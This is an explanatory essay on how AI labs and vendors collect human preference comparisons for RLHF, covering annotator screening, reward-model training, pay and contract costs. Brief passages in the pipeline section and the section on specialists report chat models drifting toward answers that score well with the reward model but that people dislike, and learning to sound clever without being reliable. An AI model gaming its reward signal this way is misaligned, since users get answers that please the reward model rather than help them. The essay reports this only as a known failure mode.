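# Unpublished know-how in collecting human preference data for chat models

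## What preference data is and what the labs kept private

Preference data is a record of which answers people liked better. A person, called an annotator, reads a request to a chat model and two or more of the model's answers, then marks the one they prefer. Each judgement between two answers is called a comparison. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama have all trained their models on comparisons made by people, and Meta has collected more than a million of them. Sources also call annotators labelers, crowdworkers, contractors or taskers.

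Chat models need preference data because the first stage of training teaches them to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, and they find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns those judgements into a training signal. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summaries of text, and in 2022 OpenAI published an account of using it on a broad range of everyday requests.

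The algorithms in that account were public from the start, but the large developers have published little since 2023 about most of the decisions in collecting the judgements. These include whom to hire, what to tell them, which requests to show them, how to spot careless work and when to start again with a newer model.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, a vendor that recruits and manages annotators for AI developers.

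The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to a set of prompts. A prompt is whatever the user types in. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A demonstration gives the model one good answer to copy but no information about what would have made another answer worse.

To collect comparisons, a contractor ranked several of the fine-tuned model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking four to nine answers at a time saved effort, since a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

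The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for a given prompt and answer. A higher number predicts that annotators would like the answer more. Once trained on a limited number of human judgements, the reward model can score any number of new answers without more work from annotators.

Reinforcement learning came last. The chat model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the chat model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Left alone, this goes too far. A reward model is a rough copy of its annotators' taste, and a chat model under enough pressure can drift towards answers that score well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting. In simplified form, training tries to maximize

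r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the model being trained, π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more likely than it was under the supervised model needs a higher score to offset the penalty.

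The steps after the demonstrations can be repeated in rounds. In each round, annotators compare answers from the improved model, the team trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and the chat model goes through reinforcement learning again. For InstructGPT, most of the compared answers came from supervised models, and only some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

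Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take three points. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Other annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

### From a choice to a score

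The reward model learns from one comparison at a time. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this over all the pairs in a ranking.

Suppose the reward model gives the first of two answers a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator will choose the first answer. If the annotator does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chooses the second, the gap changes sign, σ(−0.8) is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same two losses because the loss depends only on the gap, so a reward score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

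The size of the correction also depends on the annotator's choice. It equals one minus the probability of that choice, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. If the first answer really was better and a tired annotator clicked on the wrong one, the mistake would pull on the scores more than twice as hard as the correct choice would have. The formula doesn't distinguish such mistakes from honest differences of taste. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of the comparisons might have gone the other way with a different annotator. The loss function fits in one line of a paper, but handling these disagreements takes much more explanation, and the companies mostly kept that kind of knowledge private.

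### Documents, data and know-how

"Unpublished" can mean three different things, and each of them holds up an outsider in a different way.

A company can withhold documents, such as its annotator guidelines, screening tests and vendor contracts. These are the easiest secrets to lose control of, because a contractor can give a journalist a copy of the guidelines that is as useful as the original.

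A company can also withhold data, meaning the prompts and the comparisons. OpenAI released 179,000 comparisons from an earlier project on summarization and a smaller set on long answers to questions, but none from the GPT series. A copied dataset is worth less to a rival than a copied document. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains that developers get the most from on-policy data, which compares answers from the model they are training or a close relative of it. Different models write differently, and judgements about one model's habits transfer imperfectly to another. A rival with the whole dataset would therefore probably still want to collect more.

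Labs also have tacit know-how, which people pick up by doing the work and which written instructions do not fully convey. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI, gave an example in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI's earlier models were meant to continue a text helpfully, and annotators found it hard to say what a good continuation was. When the team switched to chat, annotators already had an intuition about how a helpful robot should behave, and sensible behavior became much easier to get. Rewriting the guidelines would not obviously have led the team to change the task.

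The three overlap. Anthropic's researchers had chosen dialogue for a similar reason and said so in print in 2022, so one company published what another had learned through hard experience. While the InstructGPT contractors worked, OpenAI's researchers answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Those answers were documents in the sense that they were written down, but it is hard to imagine anyone publishing them or an outsider making much use of them.

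### What the developers disclosed

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) is the most systematic check on the public record. It surveys papers, technical reports and model cards for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis examined each family's documentation using the same ten questions, including how the developer hired annotators, where the prompts came from and whether anyone filtered the results. The three best-documented projects, all from 2022 and 2023, compare with the 2025 reports as follows.

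| | OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic (2022) | Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Main developers in 2025, after Chalkidis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | About 40 contractors; vendors, selection criteria and demographics | US workers from Mechanical Turk (Amazon's market for small online tasks) and Upwork; demographics | Entry tests; no headcount or demographics | Anthropic and Meta mention outside suppliers; no selection criteria |
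| Guidelines | Final version in full | Excerpts and screenshots | Summary of the criteria | Six criteria for Qwen 2.5; otherwise none |
| Prompts | Source and filters, but not the prompts | Annotators wrote them; public | Annotators wrote them; private | Llama 4: automatic classifiers help select them; otherwise nothing |
| Quality control | Agreement rates | No filter on agreement; weakest preferences left out | Manual review, apparently of demonstrations only | Llama 4: automatic classifiers; nothing on checking annotators |
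| Rounds | The loop, without a timetable | Roughly weekly updates for about five weeks | Weekly batches | GPT-5 and Claude 4: no account of how human data was used |

Even the fullest column is incomplete. The InstructGPT guidelines that OpenAI released are the final version, and the instructions had changed during the project. Chalkidis notes, citing the paper's appendix, that contractors prioritized helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A team that followed the released guidelines exactly would therefore have collected somewhat different data from OpenAI's.

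Chalkidis finds detailed disclosure only in the early projects of three model families, GPT, Claude and Llama. In each family, disclosure later fell steeply or stopped. The survey is a working paper by one author and leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral and Kimi. Chalkidis also misreads one of InstructGPT's tables, mistaking prompts written by customers for customer preferences. These weaknesses don't affect the main finding, which anyone can check by looking for an annotator headcount in the GPT-5 documentation. The survey ends in September 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, still has a section headed "Crowd workers", but it takes up less than a page, too short to include guidelines or a screening test.

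It is not entirely clear why the developers began to disclose less. Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy but gives more weight to other explanations. Reports now concentrate on reasoning, images and the use of tools, and there may have been little new to say about human feedback. Developers have also come to rely more on AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Meta had already written that most of Llama 3's training data came from models. An empty cell in the table for 2022 would therefore mean that a company kept its method private, but one for 2025 could also mean that the company had fewer annotators to write about. There is some evidence against that second explanation, because journalists have reported since 2023 on large annotation workforces, many of them in poorer countries, that the companies' own reports leave out.

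According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This claim is only about releases that combine the model, data and methods. Large public sets of human comparisons do exist, and Lambert names the HelpSteer series from the chipmaker NVIDIA as the largest recent ones. Complete releases are missing partly because vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers, sometimes in the fine print, to release the data they bought. In addition, many new teams use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead of collecting human comparisons, so they have none to publish.

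### The claim about rivals

In 2024, Patel asked Schulman whether the companies that had worked out the finicky details of data collection would have a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors. Schulman thought there was "something of a moat", because post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a product, is a complex operation that needs many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge".

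Patel pointed out that the GPT-4 of that spring scored about a hundred points above the original GPT-4 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With that lead, people prefer the newer version in about 64 of 100 direct comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, and nearly all the causes he named involved data: its quality, its quantity, more cycles of deploying a model and collecting data again, and changes in what annotators were asked to record.

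In the same answer, however, Schulman said that a competitor can train on the outputs of a stronger model, or have that model judge comparisons in place of annotators, and that this "catches you up to a large extent". He guessed that the biggest companies held back from it because of terms of service and pride, and that smaller ones were doing it to get started. Because he worked at OpenAI at the time and had good reason to rate the company's skill highly, this concession carries more weight than the claim it qualifies.

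The testable claim is that developers who lacked the unpublished knowledge built worse chat models, or built them later, than they would have with it. InstructGPT offers some early support. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the resulting models did slightly worse than a model trained on demonstrations for only about 13,000 prompts, and annotators clearly preferred InstructGPT to them. The comparison favored InstructGPT, though, because the test prompts came from the same source as most of its training prompts.

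Meta started training its reward models for Llama 2 on open datasets, including comparisons published by its competitor Anthropic, while its own annotators were still at work. This suggests that withholding such data hinders others, at least at the start.

Money and the underlying model compete with secrecy as explanations throughout. Lambert puts the price of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions, and a team without that budget could not have done it even with every guideline. Schulman observed that the companies with the most serious post-training also had the most serious pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from raw text. When one company's chat model beats another's, that company usually has both the better annotators and the bigger base model.

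## Recruiting and screening annotators

A reward model learns its annotators' preferences, so hiring different people produces a different model. OpenAI and Meta both published the tests their applicants took, including the pass marks. Anthropic described how it managed without an entry test.

### OpenAI's screening test

The InstructGPT contractors would be reading prompts from OpenAI's customers, some of which were sexual, violent or political. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who could spot potentially harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They judged an initial pool of candidates on four criteria.

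- **Flagging sensitive text.** Researchers collected prompts and answers, some of them likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and labeled them all. They then measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to real customer prompts by overall quality, and researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- **Writing sensitive demonstrations.** Candidates answered a small set of prompts that called for nuance. Researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
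- **Self-assessed range.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked about competence instead.

OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The self-assessment had no right answer, and the researchers ultimately chose the annotators subjectively from anonymized results.

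InstructGPT candidates had to agree with the researchers' rankings about 75% of the time, which is a demanding mark. Guessing at random between two answers would score 50%, and in OpenAI's earlier summarization project, a narrower task, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take four points.

Three of the four criteria favor people who judge as the researchers do. A candidate with a defensible but different idea of what is offensive would lose points on flagging, and the score would not distinguish them from a careless candidate. This is in tension with the aim of finding people sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Only the self-assessment favored variety, and OpenAI had to take candidates at their word on it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators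 and themselves, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

An outsider could copy the format of this test in an afternoon, but OpenAI's description doesn't include the test items or the researchers' own labels for them. Before using the method, a team has to get its own researchers to agree on what a good answer is, which is probably most of the work.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35. Four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%), and seven other countries had one each. OpenAI described this as "mostly" the US or Southeast Asia, which is true only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia. Almost nine in ten had a university degree, but none had a doctorate. A similar share thought the pay was fair, though OpenAI did not publish the pay rate. More than half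 the contractors did not answer, so these figures give only a rough idea of who did the work.

### The unscreened annotators

InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the annotators who passed the screening test. OpenAI checked this with a held-out group of annotators, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the screened annotators did. They also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points) compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened annotators.

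In a related check, OpenAI split the screened annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The drop was under three points, so most of what the models had learned must have been preferences that the annotators shared.

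Annotators who had not been screened also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the 40 screened annotators, but much weaker evidence that the screening test was worth running. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, though they should have agreed less if screening had made annotators consistent. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why. However, the test selected for agreement with the researchers, which they do not report for the unscreened group.

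The test also concentrated on sensitive material, but annotators tagged only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as sensitive. A group could handle those prompts badly and still have good average results. Both groups also came from the labor market of two vendors, so the experiment can't show how people outside it would have judged.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's exams

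In the same period, Anthropic selected workers after they had started. It invited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification, which marks a good record. It had also tried the site's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, though it judged this only by spot checks. The workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn.

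Anthropic's researchers then read the conversations of the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that someone who writes well and draws the model into interesting discussions will also judge its answers well, and writing is much easier to check than judgement. They vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way. The regular group came to about 30 people, roughly half from each site.

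Mechanical Turk pays by the task, while Upwork makes it easy to pay by the hour. Hourly pay made it easier for Anthropic to encourage very careful work, but people paid by the task were much faster and supplied 80–85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. When workers pointed out that one type of model was slow to reply, the company raised the rate for those tasks.

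Anthropic measured agreement only in retrospect. Its crowdworkers and its researchers chose the same answer about 63% of the time, so the average worker would have scored well below OpenAI's cutoff, although the two companies used different tasks. Anthropic still trained models that people clearly preferred to the ones it started with. Its researchers had hoped that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They also found that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a strict cutoff could have removed some of the most useful people.

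*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role annotators' judgements are supposed to play, interprets Anthropic's method as a search for expertise. If a comparison is evidence about which answer really is better, a company should look for people who think well about complex questions. This interpretation is slightly generous, since Anthropic's researchers also said that spot-checking people's writing was simpler.

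Meta tested its applicants for Llama 2 far more heavily, in four stages.

| Test | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, with two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria; 4 out of 5 for writing |
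| Quality judgements | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average above 4 |

The third mark is 27 out of 31, or 87%. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other much less often than that on summaries, so Meta presumably chose questions on which its own staff mostly agreed. Such questions will identify applicants who have misunderstood the guidelines, but they are little use for predicting how someone will decide a close case. Meta reported neither how many applicants failed nor any comparison with unscreened annotators, so it is hard to know whether the extra tests improved the data.

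### A small team or a large pool

Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small because they wanted close communication with contractors who did the work full-time. A researcher can settle a question in the chat room and expect all 40 people to apply the answer that afternoon. If there are thousands of annotators, the answer has to go through written guidelines and layers of managers, and some people will miss it.

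In a small team, each person's habits have a large effect on the data. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, or around 830 per contractor if they shared the work evenly. Small teams also cover fewer languages and backgrounds. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their contractors mainly spoke English and were clearly not representative of everyone the models would affect.

A large pool of annotators can cover more subjects, and some individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 63% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three will then be right 69% of the time, and it takes a majority of five to match one annotator who is right 73% of the time. A developer can instead collect one judgement on each of many more pairs, as Anthropic did, and leave the averaging to the reward model.

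Neither approach helps with mistakes that all the annotators make. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, and hiring more workers who didn't check the links would not have fixed this.

A large pool can also represent a narrower range of people than its size suggests. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of about 4% each, while OpenAI's team of 40 averaged 2.5% each. Anthropic recruited on Mechanical Turk only in the US, and 94 of the 115 workers outside its regular group who answered its survey were white. OpenAI's small team included at least ten nationalities. On this evidence, the diversity of annotators depends more on where a company recruits than on how many people it hires.

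Removing unreliable annotators has drawbacks too, because it changes whose opinions the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. Filtering them out flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### From generalists to specialists

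All three companies were mainly hiring generalists who could read carefully and write clearly. That was enough while the worse of two answers often ignored the instruction or rambled. When both answers are fluent and plausible, they may differ only in a step of a proof or the reading of a statute, and a generalist may be unable to tell which is better. Anthropic saw an early sign of this in 2022, when its reward models became less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. Its researchers suggested, as one explanation, that sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart.

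*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of building a reward model, reports that for some prompts, annotators without expertise in the field could not easily tell which answer was better. The developers gave annotators help from language models, which worked better than human judgement alone, particularly on tasks with objectively right answers. Hiring specialists is therefore not the only solution, at least where someone can check the answer with tools.

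Large developers have still bought a great deal of specialist work. According to The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions in medicine, law, physics and other fields. For one question, biologists had to compare laboratory methods for testing how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and recommend one for a budget under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost around $200. By comparison, the demonstrations that InstructGPT's contractors wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, or perhaps 65 words.

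Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Many had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. They wrote realistic requests, ideal answers and rubrics (detailed lists of what a good answer must contain). For some projects, the requests had to be "stumpers", meaning that the current model failed them.

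Dzieza attributes this demand to a worry that chat models trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without being reliable enough to be useful. Programmers can test code by running it, but financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics for grading them. Much of this work no longer produces preference data in the strict sense. A developer can apply a rubric to any number of answers to the same request, whereas a comparison covers only one pair, which helps explain why developers can afford specialists' rates.

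Advertised and reported pay now varies widely. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who started at $15 an hour with a subsidiary of Scale AI, prompting models and rating their answers for correctness and conciseness. In 2025, Nieman Lab reported on a journalist earning about $35 an hour on the gig platform Outlier. By October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

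A professional qualification doesn't guarantee a high rate. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, compared advertised rates for law, medicine and finance in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. The median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

Hourly rates also overstate what people earn, because the work is intermittent. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, less than three hours' work at the $50–60 an hour Mercor offers generalists.

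Even "generalist" jobs can now require a university education. In its job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor asks for a current or recent master's student, or someone with two to three years' experience and a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution". Applicants send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid assessment. Mercor does not explain in the advertisement how it grades the assessment, which is what another developer would most want to know.

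Even a well-chosen annotator may submit work that doesn't reflect their own judgement. One retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed for each task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and used chatbots to help write prompts that were meant to make a chatbot fail.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts' judgements with crowdworkers', using a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these 2,885 pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

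The choice of annotators made no difference to the overall ranking of the six models in the dataset. Jha suspects that it matters more for training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, but did not test this. A reward model also averages over many comparisons, so the effect could be smaller than one would expect from the 9.2% figure. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on half the pairs, so a developer that pays one specialist to label each pair gets labels that a second specialist might well reject.

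## Buying comparisons from vendors

A developer that doesn't want to find and test annotators itself can pay a vendor to do it. The large labs have written little about what that involves. Nathan Lambert, who led the RLHF team at Hugging Face before moving to the Allen Institute for AI, has written a good deal about it, including about a purchase that went badly.

### Getting a contract

A vendor can organize only so many capable people at once, so a developer may need more than money to get served quickly. Lambert compares access to the best vendors with access to Nvidia's newest chips, which depends on whom you know. Vendors often discount the first batches to encourage a team to keep buying, but they favor customers with large budgets and well-known names that will look good on a customer list. A newcomer may have to wait or try a younger vendor. Lambert guesses in *Futures of the data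 foundry business model*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects, that most new vendors got started by serving customers Scale AI had turned away.

A signed contract doesn't guarantee delivery. Lambert has heard of vendors that handed over the agreed data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Other vendors advertised his employers as customers, though those companies had never bought anything from them, and said they "didn't know how that happened" when he asked. These are one buyer's accounts and he doesn't name the vendors, but a first-time buyer wouldn't learn of such problems from a research paper.

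Contracts usually ban the buyer from releasing the data, which protects the vendor because it can't sell data that anyone can download. Buyers can evidently get permission sometimes. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations that Hugging Face commissioned and then published.

Next, the buyer and vendor agree on dates and on instructions for the annotators, including priorities and how to handle corner cases. Few annotators are qualified in mathematics and code, so the buyer must book them weeks ahead. A team that would rather collect the data a month later, from a better model, often can't just postpone, because the vendor has already scheduled its annotators' work, much as a lab schedules the use of its computing clusters.

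### Six weeks of deliveries

A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and typically runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. In Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast recorded as Meta released that model in July 2023, Lambert said that the vendor starts with small batches and sends more data each time. Between deliveries, the buyer reads samples and asks for changes.

Buyers often discard much of the early data because they and the vendor are still working out what counts as a better answer. An annotator who has read the instructions may still favor long answers or skip checking a fact, and nobody finds out until the buyer reads the first judgements. Once the buyer corrects the instructions, the old judgements no longer match them. The buyer's model has usually changed by then too, so comparisons of its earlier answers are less useful.

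Discarding the early batches wastes less than it seems to because later batches are larger. If the six deliveries contain 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 25% of the data, a buyer who throws away the first two loses a third of the weeks but only 15% of the data, worth $75,000.

The team hopes to see the data improving its model by week four or five. To find out, it has to run its whole training process on each delivery and test the result before the next one arrives. It can then tell the vendor what the model still does badly. If this takes a month, most of the money has been spent by the time the team gets its first result. The annotators keep working in the meantime because the vendor has reserved them for those weeks.

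Hugging Face ran into this problem on its first attempt to buy human preferences. Lambert recalls that the team wasn't ready to turn the data into meaningful gains on its evaluations, and that in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. On another podcast, Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, he added that many pairs consisted of two bad answers, and that the team didn't know whether it could use them. An annotator can still pick the less bad answer, and Lambert accepts in his textbook that a model can learn from such a pair if the label is right. But he suspected that companies like OpenAI had learned to collect almost only pairs of good answers.

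This case is evidence about whether money can replace know-how. Hugging Face had a vendor, a budget and the published algorithms, but still gained little from the comparisons it bought. However, the contract was small, and Hugging Face's models were probably weaker than the big labs', so more of the pairs would have contained two bad answers however well the team ran the project.

The purchased demonstrations turned out fine. Demonstrations are easier to buy than comparisons because people write them from scratch. They don't depend on the buyer's latest model, so they stay useful while the team gets its training code working.

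Lambert thinks even experienced developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the work. In *Llama 2*, an Interconnects post from the week of that model's release, he wrote that this kind of RLHF needs a team of at least six to ten people, compared with one to three for a good model trained only on demonstrations, partly because contracts and dealings with outside companies take time.

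### Demonstrations or comparisons

A developer has to decide which kind of data to buy before signing a contract with a vendor. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began with public collections of instructions and answers, but found that many third-party collections lacked variety and quality. Meta set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller number written by its vendors' annotators, and the results notably improved. It stopped buying these demonstrations when it had 27,540.

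Meta's researchers then examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with those of the model trained on the demonstrations. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. An annotator who writes no better than the model can't improve it much by writing examples, but may still judge its answers well. Meta shifted its effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them.

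The researchers gave no figure for "often" and didn't report whether the people judging knew which answers came from the model. They also didn't say whether the model had seen the 180 prompts in training, which would have let it imitate the answers it was compared with. The sample size is less of a worry, because with 180 examples a result near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is good enough for deciding where to spend money. At five minutes an example, the check would take one person 15 hours. Any team could have done it, but before Meta published the result, a team that didn't think of it might have kept paying for demonstrations.

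Touvron and colleagues also gave a more general reason, which Interconnects quotes. A model trained on demonstrations learns from careless annotators as well as good ones, and the skill of the best writers limits how good it can get. Thomas Scialom, one of the paper's senior researchers, later told Lambert that he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF. Lambert called this a huge departure from what people in the field had believed a year earlier.

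The best choice was different for a developer with less money. In *RLHF 201*, Lambert said that demonstrations written by people were still by far the best available, while human preferences carried a fairly weak signal that GPT-4 could imitate cheaply. On that view, a small team should have bought demonstrations and used a model for the comparisons, roughly the opposite of what Meta did. This advice was out of date by September 2024, when Lambert wrote that the best models were more reliable than people at writing answers on all but the most niche topics, and that the leading labs were already buying fewer demonstrations.

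Developers also pay vendors for variety. Lambert said on the 2023 podcast that if the 250 or so people listening each wrote ten prompts, they would have a solid start, but the dataset would be badly lopsided. Someone has to plan and check the tasks to get 27,000 that don't overlap. In the 2026 edition of his textbook, he names prompts and very difficult tasks as the main human data that labs buy today apart from preferences.

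### What a comparison costs

The price depends mostly on how long the work takes. Each extra question on the form, such as whether an answer is safe or contains a false statement, takes the annotator more time, and Lambert says the cost rises roughly in proportion.

Vendors don't publish their rates and Meta didn't disclose what it paid, so Lambert estimated Meta's bill by scaling up from Hugging Face's own pilot contract. His first estimate was much too high because he applied something close to the price of a whole conversation to each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. Vendors can sell conversations in which the annotator makes a choice at every turn, so one conversation yields several comparisons. Meta's dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, so the mistake would have inflated the estimate about fourfold. Lambert gave the factor as two when he first corrected the post and as four on the later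 podcast.

The last estimate in the table comes from Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, a February 2024 post. The right-hand column shows each estimate divided by the number of comparisons Meta reported.

| Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 | Total | Per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, before correction | $20–25 million | $14–18 |
| July 2023, corrected | $8 million or more | $5.60 or more |
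| *RLHF 201* | $6–8 million, possibly more | $4.20–5.60 |
| February 2024 | $6–10 million | $4.20–7.10 |

The later figures all come from one person extrapolating from a few contracts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also leave out any data that Meta bought and threw away. A later Interconnects post estimated that Meta likely spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for a final model, not counting experiments and evaluation.

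A $500,000 contract would buy roughly 70,000 to 120,000 comparisons at $4.20–7.10 each. A small customer probably pays more than Meta did. One of Latent Space's hosts put the cost of a human data point at $10, and at that price the contract would buy 50,000. Touvron and colleagues count 122,387 comparisons in Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. A new developer could therefore spend half a million dollars and end up with less data than it could download for free, although the comparisons it bought would be of its own model's responses.

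The same host estimated that a data point from OpenAI's models cost about a tenth of a cent, or one ten-thousandth of the human price. Difficult work by specialists costs the most. In 2024, Lambert published an anonymized price quote from Scale AI in which basic instructions were fairly cheap and a scientific report was extremely expensive. He wasn't sure whether the prices were per answer or per conversation, the same ambiguity that had spoiled his first estimate for Llama 2.

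### Choosing between vendors

Touvron and colleagues mention in passing that demonstrations from different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". They gave neither names nor numbers, so only Meta knows which vendor to choose. The announcements around Llama 2's release didn't help, since Surge AI claimed a part in the model's data and Scale AI was widely understood to have had one.

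Other buyers had little evidence to help them choose a vendor. Lambert wrote in *Alignment-as-a-service* that public data didn't show what a developer would gain by changing vendors, and that ordinary sales tactics heavily influenced the decision. Price may be some guide to quality. *Data labeling* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that Surge charged almost three times Scale's rates for its best data. But a customer would have to buy data from both and train on each to find out whether the difference was worth paying, and only a large developer can afford to do that.

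Large developers now buy comparisons from many vendors. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Cai said that labs work with 20 to 30 vendors because they don't trust any single one to maintain quality as volume grows. This protects a lab when one vendor's quality drops, but it also lets many more outside companies see part of what the lab is doing.

### One vendor, several rival labs

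Scale AI's co-founder Alexandr Wang told the podcast No Priors that the company began working with the OpenAI team that had invented RLHF in 2019, and that it later supplied data for nearly every major language model, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. According to Forbes, as quoted in *Alignment-as-a-service*, Scale's annualized revenue grew from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023, largely because of demand for RLHF data.

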